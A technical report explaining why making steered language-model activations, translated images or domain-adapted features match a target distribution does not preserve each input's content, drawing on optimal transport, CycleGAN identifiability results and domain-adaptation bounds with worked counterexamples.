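# Why matching activation distributions need not preserve the meaning of each input

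## Two goals: matching a distribution and keeping each input's meaning

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer until it produces an output. Researchers can change what a language model writes by altering those numbers while it runs. A common method starts with two collections of text, such as toxic and harmless comments. The researcher records the numbers each collection produces inside the model, then fits a function that makes the first set of recordings statistically similar to the second. The function acts on one input at a time, but the fitting usually compares only the two collections as wholes. Even a perfect fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the altered numbers for a particular comment still represent what that comment was about.

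### Activations, sets and maps

An activation is the vector of numbers a network holds at some layer while it processes one input. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector per token at each layer, so anyone who wants one vector per text has to pick one token's vector or combine several. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) uses the last token's vector in its toxicity experiments, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) averages over the tokens. Either way, each text becomes a point in a high-dimensional space, and a collection of texts becomes a cloud of points.

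Such a cloud is a sample from a distribution, which gives the probability that an activation falls in any given region of the space. The source set contains the activations to be changed, and the target set contains the activations they should resemble after the change.

A map T pushes the source distribution onto the target distribution if, for every region, the share of source points that T sends into the region equals the share of target points already there. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) defines a push-forward this way. For a finite set of points, the push-forward is the distribution of the points after T has moved each one. Below, a matching map is a function that makes the distribution of the source activations match that of the target activations, either exactly or in some stated statistics.

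Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. Its most common form adds a single vector, the target mean minus the source mean. Singh and colleagues use a broader term, representation surgery, for applying any function to a language model's representations. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, write the steered model as a chain. With two maps it reads

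$$\text{output} = f_3(T_2(f_2(T_1(f_1(x))))),$$

where the $f$'s are the model's own layers, frozen as training left them, and the $T$'s are the inserted maps. Whatever $T_1$ produces, $f_2$ processes exactly as it would any other vector.

### What "matched" can mean

Papers on steering and on related problems use at least five standards for a match.

- Equal means. The average changed source activation equals the average target activation. A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) shows that a linear classifier, which only weighs and adds coordinates, then predicts which set a point belongs to no better than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states the equivalence in both directions and adds a caveat: some linear scores may still rank members of one set above members of the other more often than chance.
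- Equal means and covariances. The covariances record how widely each coordinate varies and how coordinates vary together. If both distributions are Gaussian, this is already full equality, since a mean and a covariance matrix determine a Gaussian.
- Equal distribution of each coordinate, taken separately. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues train towards this by sorting the source values of a coordinate, sorting the target values, and penalising the squared gaps between the two sorted lists.
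- Equal joint distribution. Every region of the full space holds the same share of both sets. This is the push-forward condition itself, and it implies the three standards above.
- A trained classifier cannot tell the sets apart. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the procedure: label the points of one sample 0 and those of the other 1, shuffle them, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are equal, accuracy should stay near chance.

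Two sets of activations can meet the weaker standards and still differ greatly. For example, one set might consist of two equally common points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another of two equally common points, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The sets have the same mean and the same distribution for each coordinate, but the two coordinates always have the same sign in the first set and opposite signs in the second. Matching means can also fall short in real models. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues found that individual activations in Gemma2-2B, a small Google language model, have different spreads on toxic and non-toxic sentences. Adding a constant vector can match the means but not these spreads. In the classifier test, chance accuracy is weak evidence of a match if the classifier is too simple or the sample too small. A linear classifier, for instance, can do no better than chance on sets that a non-linear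 one separates easily.

Moving up this list does not help preserve the meaning of individual inputs. Even the joint distribution shows only how many points lie in each place, not which source point went there. In the third standard, sorting a column of values discards which sentence each value came from.

### The stricter goal

In this report, style means the property that the map is meant to change, and content means everything about an input that the map is meant to leave alone. One of Singh and colleagues' datasets consists of short biographies with labels for gender and for 28 professions. They moved the activations of men's biographies towards those of women's and wanted to keep the professions predictable, so here gender is the style and profession is part of the content. A set's content mix is the proportions in which kinds of content occur in it. If nurses make up a larger share of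 the women's biographies than of the men's, the two sets differ in content mix.

The stricter goal is for the map to send each source activation to its counterpart, the target-side activation with the same content. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, formalise this for domain transfer, the general problem of converting data of one kind into another. They assume that a true, invertible, content-preserving map $g^*$ generates the target data from the source data, and they count a learned map $g$ as correct only if $g(x) = g^*(x)$ for almost every $x$. For example, if the source is handwritten digits and the target is printed ones, a handwritten 2 must become a printed 2. A map that turns it into a printed 9 may still produce printed digits in the correct proportions. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*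 (2025) calls this failure content misalignment.

The later layers, which steering leaves unchanged, determine what an activation means. If a map reversed the sign of a coordinate those layers depend on, no information would be lost. A new classifier trained only on the reversed activations could recover everything by learning the opposite sign. But the later layers are not retrained, so they would still respond to a positive value as they did before, and the output would change.

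Some inputs have no counterpart. A threat with its toxicity removed may no longer be a threat, and it is then unclear what the map should have preserved. Whoever fits the map has to decide where style ends and content begins, and for some inputs no decision will be satisfactory. But the problem with matching is just as bad when style and content separate cleanly, as they do by construction in the following example.

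### A running example

Suppose the inputs are film reviews and each activation has two coordinates, (style, content). Style is 0 for source points, which are rude reviews, and 3 for target points, which are polite ones. Content is +1 if the reviewer liked the film and −1 if not, and the two values are equally common in both sets. The later layers use the content coordinate the same way for both styles.

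The intended map adds 3 to the style:

$$T(s, c) = (s + 3,\ c).$$

A second map adds 3 to the style and flips the sign of the content:

$$F(s, c) = (s + 3,\ -c).$$

$T$ sends the source points (0, +1) and (0, −1) to (3, +1) and (3, −1), while $F$ sends them to (3, −1) and (3, +1). Both maps put half the points at each of the two target positions, which is exactly the target distribution, so both meet all five standards. Even the best possible classifier could only guess whether a point was a changed source point or a target point.

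But $F$ sends every input to the wrong place. The later layers process a rude review by someone who loved the film as a polite review by someone who hated it, and a rude review by someone who hated it as a polite review by someone who loved it. A researcher who measured only rudeness would find that either map removes it completely, and could not tell from that measurement which map the fitting had found.

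### Why the pairs are usually missing

If the researcher had each source activation paired with its counterpart, $F$ would fail on the first pair, but such pairs are usually unavailable. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) addressed the same problem earlier in computer vision, where the tasks included turning photographs into paintings and horses into zebras. The paper points out that paired images are hard and expensive to obtain, that artistic tasks would need an artist to create the outputs, and that the correct output for a horse turned into a zebra is not even well defined. It therefore uses two sets of images with no pairing between them, and warns that matching the distribution of outputs does not guarantee that an individual input and its output "are paired up in a meaningful way".

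Paired examples are also hard to get for text. People can quickly label a comment as toxic or not, and large labelled collections exist. Writing a harmless version of each toxic comment that keeps everything else is slow, and sometimes, as with threats, it is unclear what that version would be. Singh and colleagues fitted their toxicity maps on sentences with human toxicity labels. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from a similar collection. The two sets are the same size, but their sentences are not paired.

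*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) uses two kinds of penalty. One compares the changed source activations with the target activations, and it has to measure a distance between distributions because the source and target activations are not paired. The other discourages needless changes, and it can work point by point because it compares each changed activation with its own original.

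Some steering methods begin with pairs of contrasting prompts. Many of them average the activation differences across pairs and add the result to every activation. This average equals the difference between the two means, so shuffling the partners would not change the steering vector.

### Couplings and optimal transport

Saying which source point belongs with which target point requires a coupling, which the two distributions alone do not provide. A coupling specifies how much of each source point's probability is paired with each target point, while keeping both distributions unchanged. According to *Statistical optimal transport* (2024), the name comes from forcing two random quantities that "had nothing to do with each other" into one joint description.

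For finite sets, a coupling is a table $P$ whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the amount of mass, or probability, that goes from source point $x_i$ to target point $y_j$. Row $i$ has to sum to the weight $a_i$ of its source point, and column $j$ to the weight $b_j$ of its target point. Every exact matching map gives a coupling with one non-zero entry in each row, but couplings in general may also split a source point among several targets. Rows and columns can also represent groups of points. In the clustered steering method that Makarov (2026) analyses in *One Vector or Many?*, the rows are clusters of toxic activations, the columns are clusters of non-toxic ones, and each entry is the amount of one cluster that goes to another.

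Optimal transport is the choice, among all couplings, of the one that moves points the least on average. The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781 as the cheapest way of carrying a pile of sand into a ditch, and the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich gave it the form with couplings in 1942. With squared distance as the cost, it is

$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - y_j\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij} = a_i,\quad \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j,\quad P_{ij} \ge 0.$$

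The running example has two source points and two target points, each with weight ½. A single entry determines the whole table, as Peyré notes for the two-by-two case. Let $p$ be the mass going from (0, +1) to (3, +1). The row and column sums then require mass $p$ from (0, −1) to (3, −1) and ½ − $p$ along each of the two crossed routes. A move that keeps the content has squared length 3² = 9, and one that reverses it has 3² + 2² = 13. The average cost is therefore 13 − 8$p$, and the share of inputs that keep their content is 2$p$.

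| Coupling | $p$ | Inputs that keep their content | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended map $T$ | ½ | all | 9 |
| Partners drawn at random | ¼ | half | 11 |
| Flipping map $F$ | 0 | none | 13 |

All three rows, and every value of $p$ in between, produce exactly the same target distribution, so matching alone is compatible with any success rate from 0 to 100 per cent.

Optimal transport singles out one of the maps that match the two distributions, and here that map is the correct one. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes optimal transport as a way to define the "least disruptive" transformation that aligns two sets of activations. Similarly, methods for translating unpaired images commonly penalise the distance between an input and its translation, as *Extremal Domain Translation with Neural Optimal Transport*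 (2023) describes.

Disruption in this sense is a distance in activation space, and the formula contains no term for content. The minimisation selects the intended pairing in the example because points with the same content happen to lie closer together. In a network whose later layers reversed the sign of the content coordinate at style 3, the counterpart of (0, +1) would instead be (3, −1). The distances would be unchanged, so the minimisation would still return $T$, which would now be wrong for every input.

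## Why many different maps match equally well

In the film-review example, the flipping map F first swaps the favourable rude reviews with the unfavourable ones, then applies the intended map T. Because the two kinds of review are equally common, the swap leaves the source distribution unchanged, so T still produces the same target distribution. The same construction works for any source distribution whose points can be rearranged without changing the distribution.

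### Rearranging the source first

Let R be an invertible map from the activation space to itself that preserves the source distribution, meaning that the share of source points that R sends into each region equals the share already there. Such a map is called a measure-preserving automorphism. In the example, R(s, c) = (s, −c), and F applies R, then T.

Suppose that T matches source to target. Take any region B of the target space, and write $T^{-1}(B)$ for the set of points that T sends into B. For a randomly drawn source point x,

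$$\Pr[T(R(x)) \in B] = \Pr[R(x) \in T^{-1}(B)] = \Pr[x \in T^{-1}(B)] = \Pr[T(x) \in B].$$

The middle step holds because R preserves the source distribution. The last quantity is the probability that the target distribution assigns to B, so applying R and then T also matches the target distribution. If T is invertible, this combined map and T alone give different outputs for every point that R moves.

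*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) also proves the converse for invertible maps. If $T$ and $T'$ both match, then $R = T^{-1} \circ T'$ preserves the source distribution, and $T' = T \circ R$. There are therefore exactly as many invertible matching maps as there are measure-preserving automorphisms of the source, so the ambiguity of the matching problem depends only on the symmetries of the source distribution.

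*Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* traces content misalignment to this ambiguity. The intended map is not identifiable, meaning that other maps satisfy the fitting criterion equally well. Shrestha and Fu (2024) point out in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* that identifiability is a property of the criterion, not of the optimisation procedure. Longer training therefore doesn't help. More unpaired data doesn't help either, because the argument above already assumes perfect knowledge of both distributions.

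### Counting the alternatives

With n distinct source points and n distinct target points, all equally weighted, each of the n! one-to-one pairings matches the target distribution exactly. The 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences that Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues used allow 32! pairings, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵. If each toxic sentence had exactly one counterpart among the non-toxic ones, only one pairing would be right. A pairing drawn at random would get one sentence right on average, whatever the value of n.

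If a distribution consists of isolated points and no two have the same probability, the points can't be rearranged without changing the distribution. But Moriakov and colleagues show that rearrangement is possible if any part of the distribution is continuous. On a uniform interval, for instance, there are infinitely many ways to swap two pieces of equal length.

Swaps like these tear neighbouring points apart, and a neural network might have trouble learning them. Smoother rearrangements exist too. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ, the reflection x → 2μ − x preserves the distribution. The distribution doesn't even have to look symmetric. If C(x) is the share of points at or below x, and the density is continuous and positive, then

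$$R(x) = C^{-1}(1 - C(x))$$

also preserves it. This map sends the 10th percentile to the 90th, the 30th to the 70th, and so on. A lopsided distribution of activations on a single coordinate therefore still has an order-reversing match.

### Means and covariances leave a free rotation

Many steering methods use affine maps, T(x) = Wx + b, and match only means and covariances. Setting b to the target mean minus W times the source mean makes the means equal for any W. If $S_s$ and $S_t$ are the source and target covariance matrices, both of full rank, what remains is the condition $W S_s W^\top = S_t$. Every matrix of the form

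$$W = S_t^{1/2}\, Q\, S_s^{-1/2}, \qquad QQ^\top = I,$$

satisfies it, as one line of algebra confirms:

$$W S_s W^\top = S_t^{1/2} Q\,(S_s^{-1/2} S_s S_s^{-1/2})\,Q^\top S_t^{1/2} = S_t^{1/2} Q Q^\top S_t^{1/2} = S_t.$$

Reading from right to left, $S_s^{-1/2}$ "whitens" the source, giving it equal variance in every direction and no correlations. The orthogonal matrix Q then rotates or reflects the result, which leaves the covariance unchanged because it is the same in every direction. Finally, $S_t^{1/2}$ gives the result the target's covariance. Every solution has this form, because for any W that satisfies the condition, $S_t^{-1/2} W S_s^{1/2}$ is orthogonal and serves as Q.

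Statisticians know that many maps match the covariance when the target is the identity. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) calls this "rotational freedom", and *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that infinitely many whitening matrices satisfy the condition. In d dimensions, W has d² entries and the covariance condition gives d(d + 1)/2 equations, which leaves d(d − 1)/2 free parameters. GPT-2 large, which Singh and colleagues steered away from toxic text, has activations with 1,280 coordinates. Matching its means and covariances leaves 818,560 free parameters, almost half the number of entries in W.

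Two dimensions are enough to see what this does to individual inputs. Let both means be zero, $S_s$ the identity and $S_t$ = diag(4, 1). If Q is a rotation by the angle θ, then

$$W_\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2\cos\theta & -2\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}.$$

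The source point (1, 0) goes to (2 cos θ, sin θ), which can be anywhere on an ellipse, depending on θ. With θ = 0 the map is (x, y) → (2x, y), and with a quarter turn it is (x, y) → (−2y, x). Using a reflection instead of a rotation can give (x, y) → (2x, −y). Suppose the later layers use the second coordinate to determine whether a reviewer liked the film. The first map keeps that information, the reflection reverses it, and the quarter turn replaces it with whatever was in the first coordinate.

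If both distributions are Gaussian, all these maps match the full distributions, not just their covariances. A standard Gaussian keeps its distribution under every rotation. For this reason, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) treats Gaussian sources as the important exception when recovering hidden independent signals from mixtures.

Singh and colleagues looked for the affine map that matches means and covariances while changing the activations as little as possible, and arrived at

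$$W^\star = S_s^{-1/2}\,(S_s^{1/2} S_t S_s^{1/2})^{1/2}\, S_s^{-1/2}.$$

In their appendix, they say that W\* is unique because $S_s$ has full rank, and that "the objective is actually irrelevant, and the constraints fully specify the solution". This is wrong, because in the two-dimensional case W\* is diag(2, 1), but every $W_\theta$ satisfies the same constraints. Their own derivation uses the objective. Differentiating it gives an equation with a symmetric matrix on one side and $I - W^{-1}$ on the other, so W must be symmetric. In the two-dimensional case, this leaves four candidates, diag(±2, ±1). Of these, diag(2, 1) moves points the least, by an average squared distance of 1, compared with 5, 9 and 13 for the others. The formula is therefore correct as the least-movement choice, but the constraints alone don't determine it.

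### Why invertibility and cycle consistency don't help

Requiring a map to be invertible, so that no information is lost, excludes some wrong maps but not F. On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, doubling a number and dropping the integer part preserves the uniform distribution but is not invertible, because it sends both 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.4. F can be undone by subtracting 3 from the style and flipping the content back.

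CycleGAN, the method that Zhu and colleagues introduced for turning horses into zebras, encourages invertibility by training two maps together: G from source to target and H from target to source. Besides matching both distributions, it penalises the cycle-consistency loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, H) = \mathbb{E}_x\lVert H(G(x)) - x\rVert + \mathbb{E}_y\lVert G(H(y)) - y\rVert,$$

which is zero when a trip there and back returns every input. F and its inverse return every review to its starting point, so the loss is zero although F translates every one of them wrongly.

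In general, if G and H have zero loss and R is an invertible map that preserves the source distribution, then G∘R and $R^{-1}$∘H also have zero loss. Both new maps still match the distributions because R and its inverse preserve the source distribution. The round trip on the source side is $R^{-1} \circ H \circ G \circ R = R^{-1} \circ R$, which returns every input, and on the target side R and its inverse cancel directly. Moriakov and colleagues prove this result, which together with the converse above describes every exact solution of the CycleGAN problem.

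Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) made the same point with handbags and shoes in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*. One network could turn striped bags into checkerboard shoes and checkerboard bags into striped shoes, and a second network could reverse both changes. The pair could still satisfy both the matching and the cycle conditions.

A further safeguard is an identity loss, which penalises the distance between an input and its own translation. This can tell T and F apart, because F moves every point further, but like optimal transport it takes no account of content. Moriakov and colleagues also prove a limit on how much it can help. If $R^{-1}$ stretches distances by at most a factor K, the total loss of the altered pair is at most

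$$\max(K, 1)\cdot \mathcal{L}(G, H) + 2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert R(x) - x\rVert,$$

where $\mathcal{L}(G, H)$ is the total loss of the original pair and α the weight of the identity term. When source and target look very different, as two types of medical scan do, α has to be small or the networks will hardly translate at all. The gap between right and wrong solutions can then be small as well.

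They tested this on brain scans, translating between two kinds of MRI image called T1 and FLAIR, and guessed that a left-right flip would nearly preserve the distribution. Without the identity term, the test loss was 0.83 for the networks' outputs and 1.01 for the same outputs flipped. But the flip lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of closeness to the true scan, from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels in the T1-to-FLAIR direction. With the identity term included (α = 10), the losses were much further apart, at 0.46 and 2.31, while the ratio for the unflipped outputs rose only to 24.6 decibels. The networks in this experiment did not flip the scans, but the loss without an identity term would have penalized a flip only slightly.

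### What image-translation networks learn in practice

Unpaired translation works surprisingly often, given how many wrong maps also match the target distribution. Galanti and colleagues proposed that the intended map tends to be the simplest one that matches, meaning the one a network can compute with the fewest layers. If so, a network just large enough to match the target could compute few of the wrong maps.

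Their toy example uses two parallel line segments with points spread evenly along each. Infinitely many maps match one segment's distribution to the other's. A network with a single hidden layer of two units can represent only two of them, one that keeps the order of the points and one that reverses it. So even in this example, preferring simple maps does not rule out a wrong one. Their paper connects the reversal to a known failure of DiscoGAN, an unpaired translation method from the same period as CycleGAN, which sometimes turned cars facing one way into cars facing the other.

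They also bound the number of minimal maps. Let C be the smallest number of layers that achieves a good match, and let h₁ and h₂ be two maps of that depth that match well. Going forward through h₁ and back through h₂ approximately preserves the source distribution and takes at most 2C layers. The number of essentially different minimal maps therefore cannot exceed the number of essentially different distribution-preserving maps of depth 2C. The proof assumes that a network's function determines its weights up to trivial changes, which they proved only for networks with one hidden layer. The bound is also reassuring only if shallow distribution-preserving maps are rare.

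The evidence on depth is more direct. Galanti and colleagues trained networks of different depths on photographs of faces and measured two things: the discrepancy, or how well a trained discriminator can separate the outputs from real target images, and the similarity between input and output according to a face-recognition network. For removing eyeglasses they found:

| Layers | Discrepancy (lower is a better match) | Similarity to the input face |
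|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.323 | 0.470 |
| 6 | 0.159 | 0.391 |
| 8 | 0.071 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.114 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| 14 | 0.081 | 0.146 |

The discrepancy hardly changes from eight layers onwards, but the similarity drops by two thirds between eight and ten layers. Someone choosing a network by its discrepancy alone would have seen little sign of this drop. We would expect this pattern if extra capacity made more wrong matches available, but it doesn't prove that the deeper networks had found an exact rearrangement of the faces, since they may have trained badly.

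To check whether distribution-preserving maps are rare, the same authors trained networks to map a dataset to itself while rewarding them for changing the images. The shallowest networks still learned to return the input. Deeper ones changed the background colour, and still deeper ones learned other maps, which the authors discounted because they failed the cycle condition. But a map can fail that condition and still match the distribution. The 14-layer network for male faces had a discrepancy of 0.10, not far above the 0.08 to 0.09 that well-matched networks reached when translating between male and female faces. The search is therefore weak evidence that such maps are rare.

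Moriakov and colleagues got a clearer result when they trained a CycleGAN to translate MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, into itself, with no reward for changing anything. The obvious solution was to return each image unchanged, but the networks tended to permute the digits, for instance turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. MNIST makes this error unusually easy because its ten classes form distinct groups of similar size, with 5,958 twos and 5,918 sixes in the training set. The researchers suspect that architecture matters too. Their brain-scan networks had skip connections, which carry an image's details directly to the output, but their digit networks did not.

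Later methods have the same problem. Shrestha and colleagues compared several on translating MNIST digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees, where the right answer is to rotate the image. Six methods without information about which digits correspond, including CycleGAN, had average pixel errors between 0.60 and 0.81. Two methods with some of that information had average errors of 0.20 and 0.35.

### Which distributions leave little freedom

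For affine maps, the shape of the distribution can greatly narrow the choice of map. After whitening both sets, choosing an affine map means choosing Q. If the map has to match the whole distribution, any two valid choices of Q differ by a rotation or reflection that preserves the whitened source. Every rotation and reflection preserves a whitened Gaussian, but very few preserve a whitened distribution with independent, non-Gaussian coordinates. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) gives the classical result that when at most one of several independent signals is Gaussian, a linear analysis can recover them up to their order and scale. A rotation or reflection that preserves such a distribution can therefore only reorder coordinates and flip signs. Reordering works only for coordinates with the same distribution, up to a sign, and flipping a single sign works only for a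 coordinate that is symmetric about its mean. If every coordinate is asymmetric and no two have the same shape, even after a sign change, only the identity preserves the distribution.

In the film review example, if 70 per cent of reviewers in both sets liked their film, F would produce a set in which 70 per cent disliked it, so its output would no longer match the other set.

Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2022), in *Identifiability Conditions for Domain Adaptation*, give more general conditions for identifying a linear map, assuming that a correct one-to-one map exists. They show that weak constraints on the third moments are enough. Third moments are averages of products of three coordinates. They reflect how lopsided a distribution is, and for a Gaussian they are all zero when measured around the mean. Gulrajani and Hashimoto warn that when the conditions fail, a spurious map can lead to wrong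 predictions even with zero loss on held-out data.

None of this helps when a map is fitted only to means and covariances, because the fit does not use any asymmetry in the activations and so leaves Q completely unconstrained.

When maps are flexible, the ambiguity returns even if the whole distribution has to match. Suppose again that 70 per cent of the reviews are favourable and 30 per cent are unfavourable, and that other coordinates vary continuously, so a map can treat some favourable reviews differently from others. The map can swap all the unfavourable reviews with favourable ones that make up another 30 per cent of the total, and leave the remaining 40 per cent alone. With suitable stretching within each group, the distribution stays exactly the same, but 60 per cent of the inputs now have the wrong content.

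That exchange is abrupt, but a smooth one is also easy to build. In a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, points at any given distance r from the centre are spread evenly around a circle. Rotating each circle by its own angle α(r) preserves the distribution, and α can be any smooth function, including one that is zero outside a narrow ring. If an invertible map f turns another distribution into this Gaussian, then applying f, then the rotation, then the inverse of f preserves that other distribution. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) reports that smooth densities in general have smooth rearrangements that mix the coordinates. Non-Gaussian distributions have the same problem. According to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), a nonlinear method can reproduce the distributions of the original signals exactly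 without recovering the signals. Shrestha and Fu prove that for any continuous, positive density on a region without holes, some continuous map other than the identity preserves the density. They also show that matching several sufficiently different subsets separately can remove the ambiguity.

Restricting the maps can thus reduce the number of matches, but the one that remains may not be the right one. If maps may only add a constant vector, exactly one matches the means. For the film reviews, that map is T. But in the network imagined earlier, whose later layers reverse the sign of content for polite reviews, the right map is F, which adding a constant vector cannot reproduce.

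## What domain adaptation proved: perfect alignment with every label wrong

Domain adaptation is the problem of training a classifier on one kind of data and then using it on another. For example, someone might have film reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable and want to classify book reviews without labelling any. In the unsupervised version, the learner gets labelled examples from a source domain (the film reviews) and unlabelled examples from a target domain (the book reviews). A popular strategy is to send both through one function g, called a shared representation, and train g until its outputs for the two domains have the same distribution. The learner fits a classifier to the labelled source outputs and then applies it to the target outputs.

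Like a matching map, this strategy can put favourable book reviews where the unfavourable film reviews are. Researchers in this field have worked out how large the resulting error can be and which assumptions would rule it out.

### The bound that motivated alignment

Let $\varepsilon_{\text{src}}(h)$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{tgt}}(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier h in the two domains, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of classifiers the learner can choose from. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues bounded the target error in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006). In the form now standard, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) restates, the bound is

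$$\varepsilon_{\text{tgt}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{src}}(h) + D + \lambda^*.$$

D is a divergence between the two domains. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the pair disagrees on source inputs and how often it disagrees on target inputs, so it is zero when the distributions are equal. The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve.

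The proof takes three steps. Call that best classifier $h^*$. On a target input, h can be wrong only if $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Replacing target disagreement with source disagreement costs at most D. And if the two disagree on a source input, one of them must be wrong there. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned}\varepsilon_{\text{tgt}}(h) &\le \varepsilon_{\text{tgt}}(h^*) + \Pr\nolimits_{\text{tgt}}[h \ne h^*] \\ &\le \varepsilon_{\text{tgt}}(h^*) + \Pr\nolimits_{\text{src}}[h \ne h^*] + D \\ &\le \varepsilon_{\text{tgt}}(h^*) + \varepsilon_{\text{src}}(h^*) + \varepsilon_{\text{src}}(h) + D,\end{aligned}$$

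and the first two terms of the last line add up to $\lambda^*$.

The learner can estimate the source error from its labelled data. It can approximate the divergence without any labels, by training a classifier to tell source from target and measuring its error. But $\lambda^*$ depends on the target labels, which the learner doesn't have. Ben-David and colleagues assumed that it was small. They knew one could construct cases where it was large, but believed that "such examples do not occur for realistic domain adaptation problems" if the class of classifiers is rich enough. Their theorem also treats g as fixed, so it doesn't guarantee that $\lambda^*$ stays small while training changes g.

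They tried the theory on a program that tags words as nouns, verbs and so on, moving it from Wall Street Journal articles to biomedical abstracts. They compared three representations:

| Representation | Training loss on source | Divergence (scale 0 to 2) | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

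Structural correspondence learning describes features by how often they occur with other features that are common in both domains. It had the lowest target error, as the theory suggests. The random projection removed almost as much of the divergence, but its error was more than twice that of the original features because it also discarded grammatical information. In this case, the high source loss revealed the failure. The original features did fairly well even though the two domains were almost completely distinguishable.

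### Training on two terms out of three

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned the bound into a training method known as DANN. It has three parts: a feature extractor g, a label predictor h and a domain classifier a, which tries to tell from the features whether an input came from the source or the target. Training looks for a balance point of

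$$\min_{g,\,h}\ \max_{a}\ \ L_{\text{label}}(h \circ g)\ -\ \alpha\, L_{\text{domain}}(a \circ g),$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the prediction loss on labelled source data, $L_{\text{domain}}$ the domain classifier's loss on both sets, and α a weight. The domain classifier learns to separate the domains while the feature extractor learns to make them inseparable. To train both at once, the method puts a "gradient reversal layer" between them. This layer passes the features forward unchanged, but flips the sign of the gradient (the signal that tells each weight how to change) on its way back to the feature extractor.

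The two losses correspond to the first two terms of the bound. Ganin and colleagues noted that the target error can be low only if some classifier does well in both domains, but nothing in the objective keeps $\lambda^*$ low.

The method often worked anyway. With computer-generated numbers as the source and photographs of house numbers as the target, it closed almost 80 per cent of the gap between a network trained on source data alone and one trained with target labels. The gains on Amazon product reviews were much smaller. Over twelve pairs of product types, accuracy averaged 76.3 per cent with DANN and 76.1 per cent for the same network without the domain classifier. A competing method, based on reconstructing corrupted inputs, clearly helped with these reviews even though it made the domains easier to tell apart. This is consistent with the theory, although Ganin and colleagues remarked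 that it seems to contradict it. The bound only limits how large the target error can be, so a representation with a large divergence may still give a small error.

Eleven years later, *Unsupervised Adaptation of 3D CT Foundation Models for 3D CBCT Segmentation* (2026) builds on the same idea to adapt models from one type of medical scan to another. It includes a theorem that its training objective makes the two feature distributions equal at the optimum. The following counterexample also starts with equal feature distributions.

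### A perfect classifier that alignment destroys

Matching alone is not enough, since a g that sends every input to the same point matches any two domains but is useless. That failure would be detectable from the high source error. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case in which g matches the domains and fails on the target without high source error.

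Each input is a single number. Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0), with label 1 above −½ and label 0 otherwise. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2), with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 otherwise. A classifier that outputs 1 for inputs between −½ and 3/2, and 0 otherwise, labels every input in both domains correctly.

Let g add 1 to the source inputs and subtract 1 from the target inputs. A single function can do this because the source inputs are all negative and the target inputs are all positive. Both sets of outputs are then uniform on (0, 1), so their distributions match exactly.

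| Inputs | Label | Position after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Source, −1 to −½ | 0 | 0 to ½ |
| Source, −½ to 0 | 1 | ½ to 1 |
| Target, 1 to 3/2 | 1 | 0 to ½ |
| Target, 3/2 to 2 | 0 | ½ to 1 |

At every position z the source label and the target label are now opposite. Whatever a classifier h answers at z, it is wrong in exactly one of the two domains. Writing $f_{\text{src}}(z)$ and $f_{\text{tgt}}(z)$ for the two correct labels at z, and 1[·] for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, its joint error is

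$$\varepsilon_{\text{src}}(h) + \varepsilon_{\text{tgt}}(h) = \int_0^1 \big(\mathbf{1}[h(z) \ne f_{\text{src}}(z)] + \mathbf{1}[h(z) \ne f_{\text{tgt}}(z)]\big)\,dz = \int_0^1 1\,dz = 1.$$

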